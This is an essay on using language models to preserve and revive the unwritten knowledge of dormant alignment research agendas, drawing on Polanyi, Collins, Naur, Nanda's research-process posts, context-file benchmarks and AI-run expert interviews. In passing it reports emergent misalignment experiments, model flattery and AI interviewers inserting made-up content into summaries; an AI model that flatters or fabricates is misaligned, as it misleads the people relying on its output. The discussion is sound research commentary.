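# Using language models to record and revive the unwritten knowledge of alignment research

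## What is lost when a research agenda stops, and what a model can read

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers and users intend. Its work divides into research agendas, which are connected lines of research, each with its own questions, methods and standards of progress. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third annual survey of the field, maps these agendas in short entries. The entry *Pragmatic interpretability*, for instance, gives the agenda's aim, which is to apply lightweight tools for looking inside a neural network to concrete safety problems without first reverse-engineering the whole network. It also gives a theory of change (such tools could soon yield monitors that detect hidden goals), some names, and an estimate of how many full-time people work on the agenda.

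For many agendas that last number is probably small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical AI safety has roughly 600 full-time equivalents, twice the estimate for 2022. Dividing them among all the agendas in the survey leaves some agendas with a handful of researchers. Agendas also change quickly. In *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an earlier edition of the survey, Gavin Leech wrote that in the five years since he entered the field "the live agendas have changed completely". The 2025 survey's notes on method list agendas and organisations from which the reviewers knew of no public technical output that year, followed by a section headed "Graveyard".

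A dormant agenda is one that nobody is actively working on, though its papers, code and discussions survive. Some agendas go dormant because they failed, and their end is no loss. Others stop because two or three people changed jobs or ran out of money. Here, reviving an agenda means that new people become able to extend it, which requires more than reproducing its published results.

The newcomers start from the archive, which is everything the agenda left in readable form, such as papers, code, experiment logs, forum threads, notes and recordings. In alignment, much of this is public because researchers post drafts and arguments on open sites such as the Alignment Forum. It is harder to list what the departing researchers knew, such as why they gave up an approach after a week, which of two plots convinced them, and what they would have tried next. Businesses have the same problem, which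 *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) calls "corporate amnesia", a term from the management literature.

### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is what a practitioner knows and uses but has not written down, or cannot. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (reissued in 2009) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) he worked the point out on a bicycle. A rider who tips by an angle α has to steer into a curve on the side of the fall, and the radius r of that curve should be proportional to the square of the speed v divided by the angle:

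r ∝ v²/α

To stay balanced, a cyclist must steer a wider curve at higher speed and a tighter one at a steeper tilt. Cyclists follow the formula for this without having heard of it, and nobody learns to ride by memorising it.

Polanyi thought that a text could teach a skill to a reader who goes on to practise it. Somebody who has never seen a car, he wrote, can learn a driving manual by heart, sit at the wheel, match the illustrations to the parts and try out the instructions. In time that person learns to drive, and the text moves to the back of the driver's mind. He therefore claimed that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, so even a perfect written record needs a reader who can apply it. He also claimed that no rules account for how a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry, and that at the outset the scientist has only a vague sense of where it leads.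 Alignment researchers call this research taste, the judgement of which questions, framings and results are worth pursuing.

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* finds the "cannot" in Polanyi's phrase ambiguous. It may mean that people cannot tell everything they know at any one moment, or that there are things they could never tell. The difference matters a lot for a dormant agenda, because on the weaker reading a patient enough interviewer could record the researchers' unwritten knowledge before they scatter, while on the stronger one no interviewer could record all of it.

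Harry Collins, a sociologist who has spent some 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), according to what hinders making it explicit.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could say but have not said. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, Collins describes it as tacit "for no deep reason". Either somebody is keeping a secret, or the expert does not realise what the learner lacks and so never mentions it, which he calls "mismatched saliences". Alignment research must contain a lot of this knowledge. Imagine a researcher who trained a family of small models, dropped the runs that diverged, and noticed that the effect in her paper appears only above a certain batch size (the number of training examples a model processes before each adjustment). She would tell anyone who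 asked, but nobody has, because a newcomer has no reason to suspect the batch size. Such knowledge can be captured by elicitation, which means drawing it out of an expert by interview, thinking aloud or observation, or by codification, which means turning it into text, code or rules that someone who was not there can use.

Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like a cyclist's balance. Alignment research involves little of it, because researchers work at a keyboard. The main example is typing, which Collins discusses as somatic knowledge. Evidence from other fields may therefore not carry over. If newcomers to a laboratory fail partly because they lack manual skill, their failure is a poor guide to what would happen in alignment.

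Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person acquires it only by taking part. Collins's examples are the rules of a language and the ability to get through traffic. In alignment, the closest equivalent is a group's sense of what counts as progress. If someone shows that a toy network solves its task by an unexpected mechanism, the people working on the agenda will have a view on whether this is progress or a curiosity. A new member absorbs that view by watching them react to dozens of such results. Collins holds that relational and somatic tacit knowledge can in principle become explicit, but that collective tacit knowledge cannot "as far as we can foresee". He adds that this is not a prophecy and that somebody may yet explain it.

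He also warns that these kinds of knowledge usually occur together and feel alike to the person who lacks them, since the remedy is always contact with someone who knows. This makes a revival harder to measure, because newcomers who stall cannot easily tell whether they are missing a fact that somebody forgot to mention or a judgement that takes years to form.

Collins has since applied the scheme to language models. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) revisit a small survey in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a radical critique of their detectors, written by a physics professor. One respondent called the paper professionally done, but the physicists still chose not to study it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the citations stayed within a closed circle, the style seemed off, and the argument belonged to an anti-relativity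 genre they regarded as long finished. Collins and Thorne conclude that physicists learn to judge papers this way through conversation within small closed groups, and that language models, which learn from text, have no access to those conversations.

Part of this argument is weaker than it looks, because a program with a search tool can look up an unknown journal, a thin publication record or circular citations. It is harder to decide how much these signs should count and when to consider a strange idea anyway, and two of the respondents mentioned the risk of missing a real insight. Alignment researchers also hold more of their discussions in writing than gravitational-wave physicists do. Collins and Thorne count email and text messages as a continuation of conversation among people who already know each other. By that standard, an archive with chat logs and long forum threads may hold some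 of what journal papers lack. Collins and Thorne also accept that a model able to follow speech might one day learn from a group of experts, if its exposure were structured like an apprenticeship. That is a demanding condition, since they judge that even after decades among the physicists, Collins would still lack something because he never trained in physics as a whole.

### The case against revival from documents

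The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur had reached a harsher conclusion about software forty years earlier. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) argues that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, and that documentation is secondary. Naur used "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, in which a person who has a theory of something can do it and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

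His main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a machine. Group A had written a good one. Group B wanted to adapt it to a modest extension of the language on a different computer, and received the annotated program text, much written design discussion and personal advice from group A. Group B sent its design proposals to group A for review. Several major proposals ignored facilities the compiler already had and added patches that would have destroyed its power and simplicity. Group A spotted these cases instantly and proposed simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but many additions had made it ineffective.

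The documentation discussed the neglected facilities at length, so Group B had the information but failed to see that it applied to the problem in front of them. Naur thought this failure unavoidable, because modifying a program well requires recognising how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and such resemblances, like those between faces or the tastes of wines, can't be reduced to written criteria.

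The argument shows that a list of rules will not convey the theory, but it does not show that only a person can learn it. This gap is easier to see now than in 1985, because a neural network can learn to recognise faces from examples without anyone stating criteria. Still, it is doubtful whether the archive of one small agenda contains enough examples of good judgement to learn from.

Naur also described programs as living, dying and reviving. A program dies when the team that has its theory dissolves, even if it still runs and produces useful results. The death becomes visible when nobody can respond intelligently to a request for changes. Research agendas fit this description well. The code of a dormant agenda may still run and other researchers may still cite its papers, even though nobody can say what to try next. Naur wrote that reviving a program from documentation alone is "strictly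 impossible". He then softened this, saying that the need would rarely arise, since a new team would nearly always include people with some knowledge of the old theory, and that an attempt would be "at best costly" and might produce a theory at odds with the surviving text. He advised discarding the program and letting the new team solve the problem afresh, which he expected to cost no more and possibly less.

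The strict claim is hard to test because few newcomers have had no contact with the original thinking. The softer claim is about effort, which people can measure. It also sets a fair standard for a revival, which has to take less effort than starting over.

Naur complained that advocates of programming methods had never run satisfactory controlled experiments, but he offered none himself and relied on his own experience and accounts from colleagues. Besides the compiler, he described an industrial monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. The programmers who had worked on it since its design diagnosed faults almost entirely from their own knowledge and the annotated program text. The groups who ran particular installations regularly got stuck, even though they had documentation and full guidance. Both examples are plausible and will be familiar to many programmers, but neither includes a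 reader with a tool that can search the documentation and answer questions about it.

Samo Burja, who writes on how institutions keep and lose knowledge, discusses the same problem in whole schools of thought in an excerpt from a draft book. He calls a tradition of knowledge living if its founders still practise it or have passed it on to people who understand it. A tradition is dead if only its outward forms survive, as with scholars who can recite Aristotle but cannot argue as he did. It is lost if nothing was passed on at all. A dormant alignment agenda does not fit neatly into any of these classes, since its texts survive and the people who understood it are often alive and working on something else. It becomes a dead tradition if newcomers adopt the texts and vocabulary without the understanding.

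Burja warns of counterfeit understanding, in which students repeat a teacher's statements without understanding them and the teacher fails to notice. Language models make this worse in one respect, by letting a newcomer produce a fluent account of an agenda within an hour. Burja's remedy is to pass on generating principles, the ways of thinking that produced the knowledge, so that successors can extend a tradition and restore its missing parts. He believes these pass mainly from master to apprentice, though he calls written attempts to convey them praiseworthy and useful. He supports his argument with historical examples rather than measurements, but he and Naur independently came to test understanding the same way, by asking whether successors can add something that fits the existing work.

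### Four ways to give a model an archive

The simplest way to give a model the archive is to paste it into the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. The model can then draw on every page when it answers, and can connect a footnote in one paper with a remark in a forum thread three years later. The window holds a limited amount of text, and the results are lost when the session ends unless someone saves them.

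Search can handle larger archives. A program cuts the documents into passages and converts each one into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. It converts the user's question the same way, finds the nearest passages and puts only those into the context window. The results therefore depend on the question. Someone who does not suspect the batch size will not ask about it, so the search will not bring up the log entry that mentions it. This is the problem Collins calls mismatched saliences, here between a person and a filing system.

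A third option is to train an existing model further on the archive, which adjusts the numerical weights that determine its output. The material then no longer has to fit into the model's context window, and the model might learn how the agenda's researchers argue as well as the facts in the archive. However, a model trained this way cannot easily show which page an answer came from, and the archive of one agenda is tiny compared with the text the model has already trained on.

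Finally, a language model can act as an agent, running code and using tools over many steps towards a goal. An agent can install the old software, repair what no longer works, rerun an experiment and compare the outcome with the published figure. Some agents already reproduce published papers. Agents can also discover facts that nobody recorded, whereas pasting, searching and training all rely on existing records. If the effect in the imaginary paper vanishes at small batch sizes, an agent that tries several sizes will find this out without contacting the researcher who knew.

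There is little evidence on how much the choice between the context window and retrieval matters. Cho and colleagues used language models to work out the unspoken steps that expert tutors follow when a pupil makes a mistake in arithmetic. Their results were consistent whether they placed examples in the context window or retrieved them by vector search. But this is a single comparison on short tutoring dialogues. A research archive is longer and messier, and the answers people want from it are less well defined.

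### Where the months of a revival go

The time a revival takes splits into three parts. Newcomers have to read to learn what the agenda claimed and why. They have to rebuild its results by getting the code to run and reproducing the published findings. They also have to develop the judgement to tell a promising next step from a dead end. As an invented example of how these parts combine, suppose that reading takes 3 months, rebuilding 4 and judgement 12.

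| Months (invented figures) | No model | Model cuts reading and rebuilding by 80% | Model cuts judgement alone by 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 3 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Rebuilding results | 4 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Regaining judgement | 12 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Total | 19 | 13.4 | 9.4 |

If a model cut the time spent on reading and rebuilding by four fifths, the total would fall from 19 months to 13.4, or by about 29%. Even if both stages took no time, 12 months would remain. Cutting the time spent on judgement by four fifths instead would save about half the total. On these figures, whether models help with judgement matters most.

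The conclusion depends on judgement being the longest part. If it took 2 months instead of 12, the first kind of model would cut the total from 9 months to 3.4, a saving of 62%. Nobody has timed the revival of a dormant alignment agenda with and without a model, so the true proportions are unknown. Polanyi, Naur and Burja all give reasons to expect judgement to be slow, but none offers a number. Judgement is also the hardest part to observe. An outsider can quiz a newcomer on the papers or check a rebuilt result against the published one in an afternoon, but may need years to find out whether the newcomer chooses good problems.

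Adding up the three parts also assumes they are independent, which they may not be. Naur thought that new programmers acquire a theory chiefly by doing the relevant work under guidance, and Polanyi's driver learns by driving. If newcomers form their judgement by rebuilding old results, handing that work to an agent could make the last stage longer. In the invented example, an increase in that stage from 12 months to 17.6 would cancel the whole saving.

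## Alignment researchers who give models their own archive

In 2022, before chatbots were in general use, alignment researchers began collecting their field's writing for machines to read. Jan Kirchner and co-authors explained why in *Researching Alignment Research* (2022). People in the field share ideas across many media to move fast, which makes the field hard for young researchers to enter. The team gathered existing work into a dataset of about 89 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. That is roughly 67 million words, at the usual rate of three quarters of an English word per token.

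The team then ran an unsupervised analysis, using a program to group the texts by similarity without predefined categories. They found that the field was growing quickly and that several subfields were emerging in parallel. They also trained a classifier on examples to tell alignment articles from other writing, and used it to find relevant articles that the first collection had missed, which they added to the dataset. An archive of a dormant agenda will probably have similar gaps to fill, since the early papers may not use the terms that people later search for.

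*A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, a shorter account on the forum LessWrong, covers the two largest non-overlapping sources, the Alignment Forum and the preprint server arXiv. The number of publications on the Forum grew rapidly between 2012 and 2022. A few researchers wrote a great many articles, while most wrote only a few. If individual agendas follow the same pattern, an agenda can lose the author of most of its archive when one person leaves. The archive would then give a model plenty of evidence about how that person thinks but very little about how their collaborators do.

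Kirchner and co-authors shared the data and hoped that tools would follow.

### Thibodeau's research assistant

Jacques Thibodeau, an independent alignment researcher who helped build the dataset, tried to make such a tool. In June 2024 he posted a call for contributors in *jacquesthibs's Quick takes*, his thread of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. He also wrote there that someone on OpenAI's alignment team had used the dataset, that Anthropic had used it for evaluations as far as he knew, and that it had become the backend of Stampy.ai, a site that answers questions about AI safety. Of these uses, only Stampy is clearly meant for newcomers, and like any search tool, it depends on the user knowing what to ask.

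Thibodeau called his project the Alignment Research Assistant. In his grant proposals, he asked for a 12-month salary to build a system that would use a suite of language models to accelerate alignment research. He planned to use any additional funding to create an organisation. His thread also advertised a weekend hackathon in July, with $2,000 in prizes, for people who wanted to build AI assistants for alignment research.

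It is hard to tell from outside how far the assistant got because, according to the call for contributors, the project would be private unless Thibodeau said otherwise. In a later comment, he described work on a different question, namely which safety agendas AI agents could speed up massively and what those agendas have in common. He suggested that it might help if results are easy to check and if the work involves more engineering than conceptual thinking. He said experiments were starting.

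Anyone who wants to revive an agenda needs an answer to that question before choosing a tool. If Thibodeau's guess is right, agents would help most with rebuilding old results, where newcomers can check their work against a published figure, and least with agendas whose main product is a definition or an argument.

### Nanda's voice memo

Neel Nanda runs a team at Google DeepMind that works on mechanistic interpretability. In an interview with Nanda, Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours described the field as trying to understand what AI models are doing, and how and why, by looking at the numbers inside them rather than at their outputs. In 2025 Nanda published a sequence of four posts about how he does research, covering the stages of a project, the mindsets a researcher needs, research taste, and writing papers.

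The opening post, *How I Think About My Research Process*, thanks Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, as co-author. Nanda had put about 200,000 tokens of his past blog posts (around 150,000 words) into its context window together with a long voice memo, a combination he calls "OP" (overpowered). The posts fill about a fifth of the model's million-token window, so Nanda did not need a search system to choose passages for him. A whole field's writing would not fit, since the 2022 dataset is about 89 times the size of the window.

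Nanda has described how he usually writes this way. He dictates at length into speech-to-text software and gives the model the unedited transcript, because he finds talking easier than typing and models understand the transcript well enough. He then uses saved prompts to have the model work on its own draft before he sees it. One kind of prompt asks for a response followed by a critique of that response. Another asks the model to list clarifying questions, guess the answers and redraft, and he reads only the second version. He also got feedback from four colleagues on the opening post.

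The routine makes it easier to codify what a researcher knows. A researcher who is about to leave an agenda might never write a long guide to it, but could probably talk about it for an hour, without repeating definitions and examples that are already in the old posts. However, a memo holds only what the speaker thought worth saying, so it won't correct for what Collins calls mismatched saliences. The clarifying questions might correct for them, but in this routine the model answers those questions itself, presumably from the same posts that left the matter unclear. If the researcher answered them instead, the exercise would become an interview.

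Readers also cannot tell what the model contributed. The finished post might follow the memo closely, or it might contain connections that Gemini found between posts written years apart. Someone would have to compare the memo and the first draft with the published text to find out. The posts show only that an expert who knows the material was satisfied with the result. Nanda could immediately spot a wrong sentence about his own methods, but readers of a dormant agenda's archive would need one of its researchers to agree to check the output.

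### What Nanda says about research taste

In these posts, Nanda also tries to record the kind of knowledge that Polanyi and Naur thought was hard to write down. In *My Research Process*, the post on taste, he defines research taste as the intuitions and good judgement that guide a researcher's open-ended or ambiguous decisions. He thinks taste covers much more than choosing a problem, which is what most people use the term for, and in *How I Think About My Research Process* he shows where a researcher uses it in each of four stages.

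During ideation, a researcher picks a problem. During exploration, the researcher has no clear hypothesis yet, and taste means telling interesting anomalies from boring ones. During understanding, the researcher tests hypotheses, and taste shows in experiments that separate one explanation from another. During distillation, the researcher reduces the findings to a few claims that others can check, and has to see which account of the work is both interesting and defensible.

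Nanda writes that talent matters for research taste, but that people mostly learn it. They do so by making predictions, seeing what they got wrong and trying again. This takes a long time because they find out late whether they were right. In his advice to newcomers, he sorts research skills by how soon a learner finds out whether they did well.

| Time until feedback | Skills that Nanda places there |
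|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result |
| Days | Understanding the concepts of the field; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; deciding whether to continue or change direction; recognising a bad idea without spending a project on it |
| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

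These are Nanda's rough estimates from supervising more than 20 papers, not measurements. They suggest that researchers get feedback within hours or days on the skills for rebuilding an old result, but wait weeks or months for feedback on their judgement about what to do next. This supports the assumption in the invented revival above that judgement takes the longest to regain.

It also explains why he values mentors. He calls what they provide "supervised data", the machine-learning term for examples labelled with the right answer. Suppose that a newcomer writes down 20 research ideas, the minimum he recommends for one session, and that each would take three months to test. Testing them one after another would take five years. A mentor can rate the whole list in an afternoon. Some ratings will be wrong, but the newcomer gets 20 lessons instead of one or two. When an agenda goes dormant,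 its newcomers lose this quick feedback. To replace it, a model that has read the archive would have to give verdicts close to those the former researchers would have given, and summarising their papers well is no evidence that it can.

Text may be able to convey some of research taste, since some of what Nanda writes down is plainly relational tacit knowledge. He says junior researchers often get stuck early in a project because they believe they should be testing hypotheses when they are still exploring. Being told this once may be enough. The same goes for his rules of thumb on when to stop, such as changing approach after five hours without learning anything new and seriously considering another project after two days.

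Nanda can describe how he designs a good experiment, but he tells newcomers he is not sure how to teach the skill except through experience. He imagines a world in which the hypothesis is true, thinks through what would follow, and looks for a consequence he could test. The best substitute for experience he offers is to study the key experiments in admired papers and ask how one might have thought of them. A model with the archive in its context could set that exercise for every paper in a dormant agenda, for instance by describing the hypothesis, holding back the experiment and asking the newcomer to propose one. The newcomer would get an answer in minutes, but only about experiments that worked well enough to be published.

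This last restriction matters because so much of the work is never published. Nanda estimates that researchers often spend more than half of a project trying to figure out what is going on and what their plan is, while papers present the final claims. He advises keeping a research log and a separate document of highlights, which would preserve some of this work if the logs are kept as well as the papers.

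### Context files for newcomers

Nanda has published a folder of context files for people who want to enter mechanistic interpretability. Newcomers can paste a file into a model before asking questions about the field, and he names one as the default for people who do not know which they need. He reasons that models help far more when given the relevant paper or the source code of the relevant software library. He also points to several tools, including one that joins all the files of a code repository into a single text file.

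He advises learners to put a survey of the field in the model's context window, explain a technique in their own words, and ask for corrections until the explanation is right. The model can also set exercises based on a foundational paper. Because models tend to flatter, he suggests that learners present their explanation as somebody else's and ask for harsh criticism. To guard against invented facts, they can ask for supporting quotations and check that they exist, or pass the answer to a second model. For coding tutorials, he allows learners to use a model as a tutor but not to copy its code, since the point is to learn.

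All of this belongs to the early part of his programme. He says newcomers should spend at most a month (about 200 working hours) on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, and only then move to longer work. He tells them to put research taste aside at first and "cheat" by extending an existing paper or taking an idea from a mentor. He thinks models struggle to beat experts but often beat novices. He wrote that in September 2025 and warned that his advice on models would soon be out of date.

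An archive assembled by one expert also conveys that expert's opinions. Nanda warns newcomers about lines of work he regards as past fads. One is the study of tiny networks trained on algorithmic tasks, which he contributed to. He thinks the field has learned that such networks are sometimes interpretable, and he is pessimistic that deeper findings about them would carry over to real models. Another is the search for circuits, the small parts of a network responsible for one task. Researchers found circuits but often had no obvious next step. Someone reading only the old papers could easily miss both judgements, but a model with Nanda's advice in its context can pass them on within seconds.

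The warnings are useful to someone who wants to revive one of these agendas because they explain why people left, which is the hardest thing to reconstruct from papers. But they come from a person who has moved on, and a model given them may discourage the newcomer from pursuing an idea that has since become feasible. Nanda offers his opinions as nudges and says that he may be wrong. It is safer to also give the model writings by people who stayed with the agenda, and to ask it where they disagree with those who left.

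### Testing whether supplied context helps

Some researchers have begun to give Nanda's advice to agents as well as to people. In a comment under *How I Think About My Research Process* on LessWrong, one reader reports distilling posts of this kind into standing instructions for the models they use, and planning to do the same for an automated safety researcher. The commenter developed the instructions on a task that required an agent to run a variation on the emergent misalignment experiments, in which training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. The agent got a link to the published code and a short request to leave out one type of training example. It had failed with older, simpler instructions but succeeded with the new ones, in noticeably fewer steps.

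This is close to a small-scale revival, since the agent extended a published result without its authors' help. But it is weak evidence, because the commenter kept adjusting the instructions until this task worked, and the agent may not do as well on the next one. The commenter had not tested the instructions systematically, the agent's makers had since changed its built-in prompt, and the commenter noted that the agent still could not carry out a brand new research project.

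Software developers do the same on a much larger scale. They put a file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, into a code repository to tell agents how the project works, and companies that develop coding agents recommend this. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested several coding agents on tasks from CTXBENCH and from SWE-bench, which consists of problems from real repositories. The files did not significantly improve performance, although records of the agents' work showed that they followed the instructions well, and tested and explored more thoroughly as a result.

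An agent can follow advice and change its behaviour without solving significantly more problems. This is a concern for anyone who plans to give an agent a list of research principles. For example, "Look for alternative explanations" is good advice, and an agent that follows it will run more checks, but someone still has to know which explanation is worth checking.

The result is less discouraging for archives than it first looks. An agent working in a repository can read the code, so a file describing the code adds little. But the agent can't learn why an approach failed in an unpublished run by exploring the repository, though it might by rerunning the experiment. Software tasks don't show that recording such facts helps, but it is more likely to help than describing the code. If so, the voice memo matters more than the old posts in Nanda's method, since the posts were already public and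 the model may have seen them in training.

Who wrote the file ought to matter for the same reason. A departing researcher can add things that no model could find, while a model that writes a guide from the archive can only rearrange what is there. It is hard to compare the two fairly. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared three ways of supplying context to two agents, after removing the original AGENTS.md from the workspace so that nothing else could leak in. One way loads the whole file at the start. Another gives the agent a hint and lets it fetch pages from a small wiki on demand. In one repository the wiki has the same content as the AGENTS.md file, but in the others a program generated the wiki and it covers more. In those repositories, a difference between the two conditions could come from the delivery, the amount of text or the author.

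Related work tests skills, which are folders of procedural knowledge that an agent can load when a task requires them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well skills work in fields from science and finance to office work. Each task comes with its own skills and a program that checks the outcome by fixed rules. Scores from different versions of the benchmark may not be comparable, because the tasks keep changing. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) used 87 tasks, only 79 of which were among the 86 in an earlier snapshot, and some of those 79 had new instructions, skills or environments.

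*SkillBuffBench* (2026) raises a bigger problem for anyone with an archive. Nearly all the evidence for skills, it argues, comes from tests in which somebody has already picked the right skill and the agent starts without any memory of earlier work. A newcomer to a dormant agenda has a folder of several hundred documents and does not know which one matters. To fill this gap, the benchmark compares an agent with no skill, one with a hand-picked skill, and one that has to choose from an installed library. It runs each with and without memory and under four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its files and tools, for a total of 24 combinations per model.

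The tasks come from working researchers in materials science and biology, who also contribute the skills they use. The paper describes the design and the tasks but does not yet report results. An alignment agenda could be added in the same form while its researchers are still around to write the skills and describe a correct outcome.

### Whether newcomers save time

Kirchner and co-authors, Thibodeau, and Nanda offer tools and testimony, but none of them reports timing newcomers with and without the material. Nanda's most relevant observation is that one group he supervised in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, was strikingly better than the group six months earlier. He attributes a good part of the difference to better language models for coding. He may well be right, but the groups had different members, and applicants may have become stronger or his supervision better.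 His observation is also about the models, not the context files.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* cites an earlier study from 2026 that recorded running time and token use for OpenAI's Codex agents and found them more efficient with an AGENTS.md file. A faster agent saves its user some waiting, but its running time doesn't show how soon the user understands the project.

Nanda's programme would suit a proper trial because its first stage has a time limit and a clear end point. By the end, learners should be able to explain a handful of core techniques and code them on a small model. Two groups of newcomers could use the same language model, one with the context files and one without, and an examiner who did not know who had the files could record the hours each person needed to get there. This would measure the time spent on reading and rebuilding, but a test of research taste would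 have to run much longer.

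## Interviews in which a model questions the expert

An interviewer can ask about what a voice memo like Nanda's leaves out, but first has to notice that something is missing. Noticing this was the hard part of interviewing experts long before language models existed.

In the 1970s and 1980s, many AI researchers built expert systems, programs that drew conclusions by applying hundreds of if-then rules. A knowledge engineer interviewed an expert, say a physician who treated blood infections, and turned the answers into rules. The engineer then ran the program on a case, and the physician objected to the result and, in doing so, revealed an exception they had never mentioned. Each round took more of a busy expert's time. Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of this work at Stanford, called knowledge acquisition the field's bottleneck. The finished programs still needed the expert, and they were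 also brittle and expensive to maintain, as Cervera (2026) notes in *Expert Mind*.

The exceptions came out because the physician was looking at a case. Experts who have to state their rules in general tend to give something close to the textbook. Cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for studying the thinking behind skilled work, therefore starts from real tasks and events. One of its best-known methods is the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s while interviewing fire commanders. The interviewer spends about two hours on a single incident and goes through it four times:

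1. The expert picks an incident in which their own judgement changed the outcome, and tells it from start to finish without interruption.
2. Interviewer and expert put the events on a timeline and mark each point where the expert could have acted differently.
3. At each of those points, the interviewer asks what the expert saw and heard, what they were trying to achieve, which options they considered and whether an earlier case came to mind.
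4. The interviewer changes the facts. What if the fire had been on another floor? What would a beginner have done here, and what would have gone wrong?

Klein's most famous case is a lieutenant who ordered his crew out of a burning house just before the floor collapsed. The lieutenant credited a sixth sense. When asked what he had noticed, he recalled that the fire had not responded to water and that the room was oddly quiet and hotter than a small kitchen fire could explain. The main fire was in the basement below them. Trainees can learn to recognize these warning signs, which they could not do if the only explanation were a sixth sense.

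In Collins's scheme, the lieutenant's knowledge was relational, because he could state it once somebody asked the right question. But the method needs a trained interviewer for every expert, and few small research agendas have one. A model could ask the questions instead, at a lower cost.

### Interviews about finished projects

LR Technologies, a consulting firm in Toulouse, has tried something close to an exit interview. The firm wants a report from each consultant every three months, covering the project's aims, difficulties, results and next steps. After a year it had received only 25% of the 1,200 reports it expected, so most projects would have had no record without an interview. A third of the reports it did receive needed further feedback.

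In *From Tacit Knowledge to Structured Documents*, Roudiere and Lento describe ASK, a system that interviews the consultant and writes the report. It runs three copies of Gemma 3 27B, a model small enough to run on a single high-end graphics card. One copy asks the questions, and another writes each answer into the draft. The third compares the draft with a list of requirements, scores each from 0 to 5, and suggests what to ask about next. The interview moves on to the next section once every requirement scores at least 4.

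Twelve consultants tried the system. A session took 94 minutes on average and contained about 30 questions. Consultants had previously needed four to five hours to write a report manually, so the system cut the time by 61% to 69%. A senior employee sorted 191 manually written reports into three groups by quality, and Gemma graded both these and the interview reports out of ten. The weakest group averaged 5.33, the middle group 5.94 and the best group 6.47, while the interview reports averaged 6.84.

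The time saved is more convincing than the grades. Gemma wrote the new reports and also graded them, and models tend to favour their own writing. Gemma ranked the handwritten reports in the same order as the senior employee did, but Roudiere and Lento give no human grades for the 12 new ones. They also did not test whether a colleague could use a report, which is what matters for reviving the knowledge.

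The consultants complained that the drafts contained invented content and had to be proofread. The section on their own tasks took 45% of the session and got the lowest satisfaction rating, 5.4 out of 10. The system kept asking similar questions when a requirement stayed unmet, and seven of the twelve consultants locked this section to force it to move on. A deeper problem is that the list of requirements limits what the interview can find, and a longer list would not solve this. A consulting firm knows that it wants to hear about difficulties and results, but the decisive item in a research agenda may be something nobody would think of listing, like the batch size in the imaginary paper above.

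Roudiere and Lento also summarise work by Kuks and colleagues (2025), who used a chatbot running on ChatGPT-5 to interview experts for a company's knowledge database. The experts liked the interviews, but the summaries had gaps and occasionally included made-up information. In both cases the conversation went better than the write-up, so it is worth keeping the full transcript and having the expert correct the summary before leaving.

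Cervera makes that correction a required step in Expert Mind, a design for energy companies whose senior engineers are about to retire. It combines interviews of 60 to 90 minutes about representative decisions, sessions in which the expert thinks aloud while working on a problem, and old reports and emails. A model extracts facts, decision rules, warning signs and lessons from this material, and the expert approves each one before it enters a searchable database. Experts can later have everything deleted. Cervera has no results yet, but plans to measure how long new staff take to get up to speed with and without the system, and aims to cut that time by more than 20%. Alignment researchers could use a similar comparison to find out whether exit interviews are worth the effort.

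### How well a model asks questions

In *Conversations at Scale*, the economists Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) had sociologists grade a model's interviewing. Their interviewer is a single model, GPT-4o, with a long prompt that draws on a guide to qualitative research. They instruct it to ask open questions, never suggest an answer, and ask for particular events instead of generalisations. It should also find out why respondents hold their views, and try another angle before giving up on a question. The critical decision method shares much of this approach, especially the preference for events.

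In a first test, sociology PhD students graded 20 transcripts twice each on a scale where 3 meant an average human expert working by text chat. The model averaged 2.95, and no transcript got a 5. A later test compared four kinds of interview.

| Interview | Grade relative to experts using text chat | Grade relative to experts meeting face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
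| Human, text chat | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Model, text chat | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Model, voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |

Each number is an average of 15 to 17 grades with a standard error of about 0.3, so the small lead of the model's voice interviews over human face-to-face interviews in the first column could be chance. The difference between talking and typing is larger and appears with both human and model interviewers. Nanda's preference for dictation is consistent with this. ASK's users could also dictate, but they did so for only about 9 of the 71 minutes they spent answering.

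The graders judged interviews with members of the public about subjects such as housing, careers and climate change. Any good sociologist can tell that "my family influenced me" needs a follow-up, but it takes knowledge of the field to notice that "we lowered the learning rate and the problem went away" leaves out the important part. A model that has read the agenda's archive may have this knowledge, but Geiecke and Jaravel did not test whether it does.

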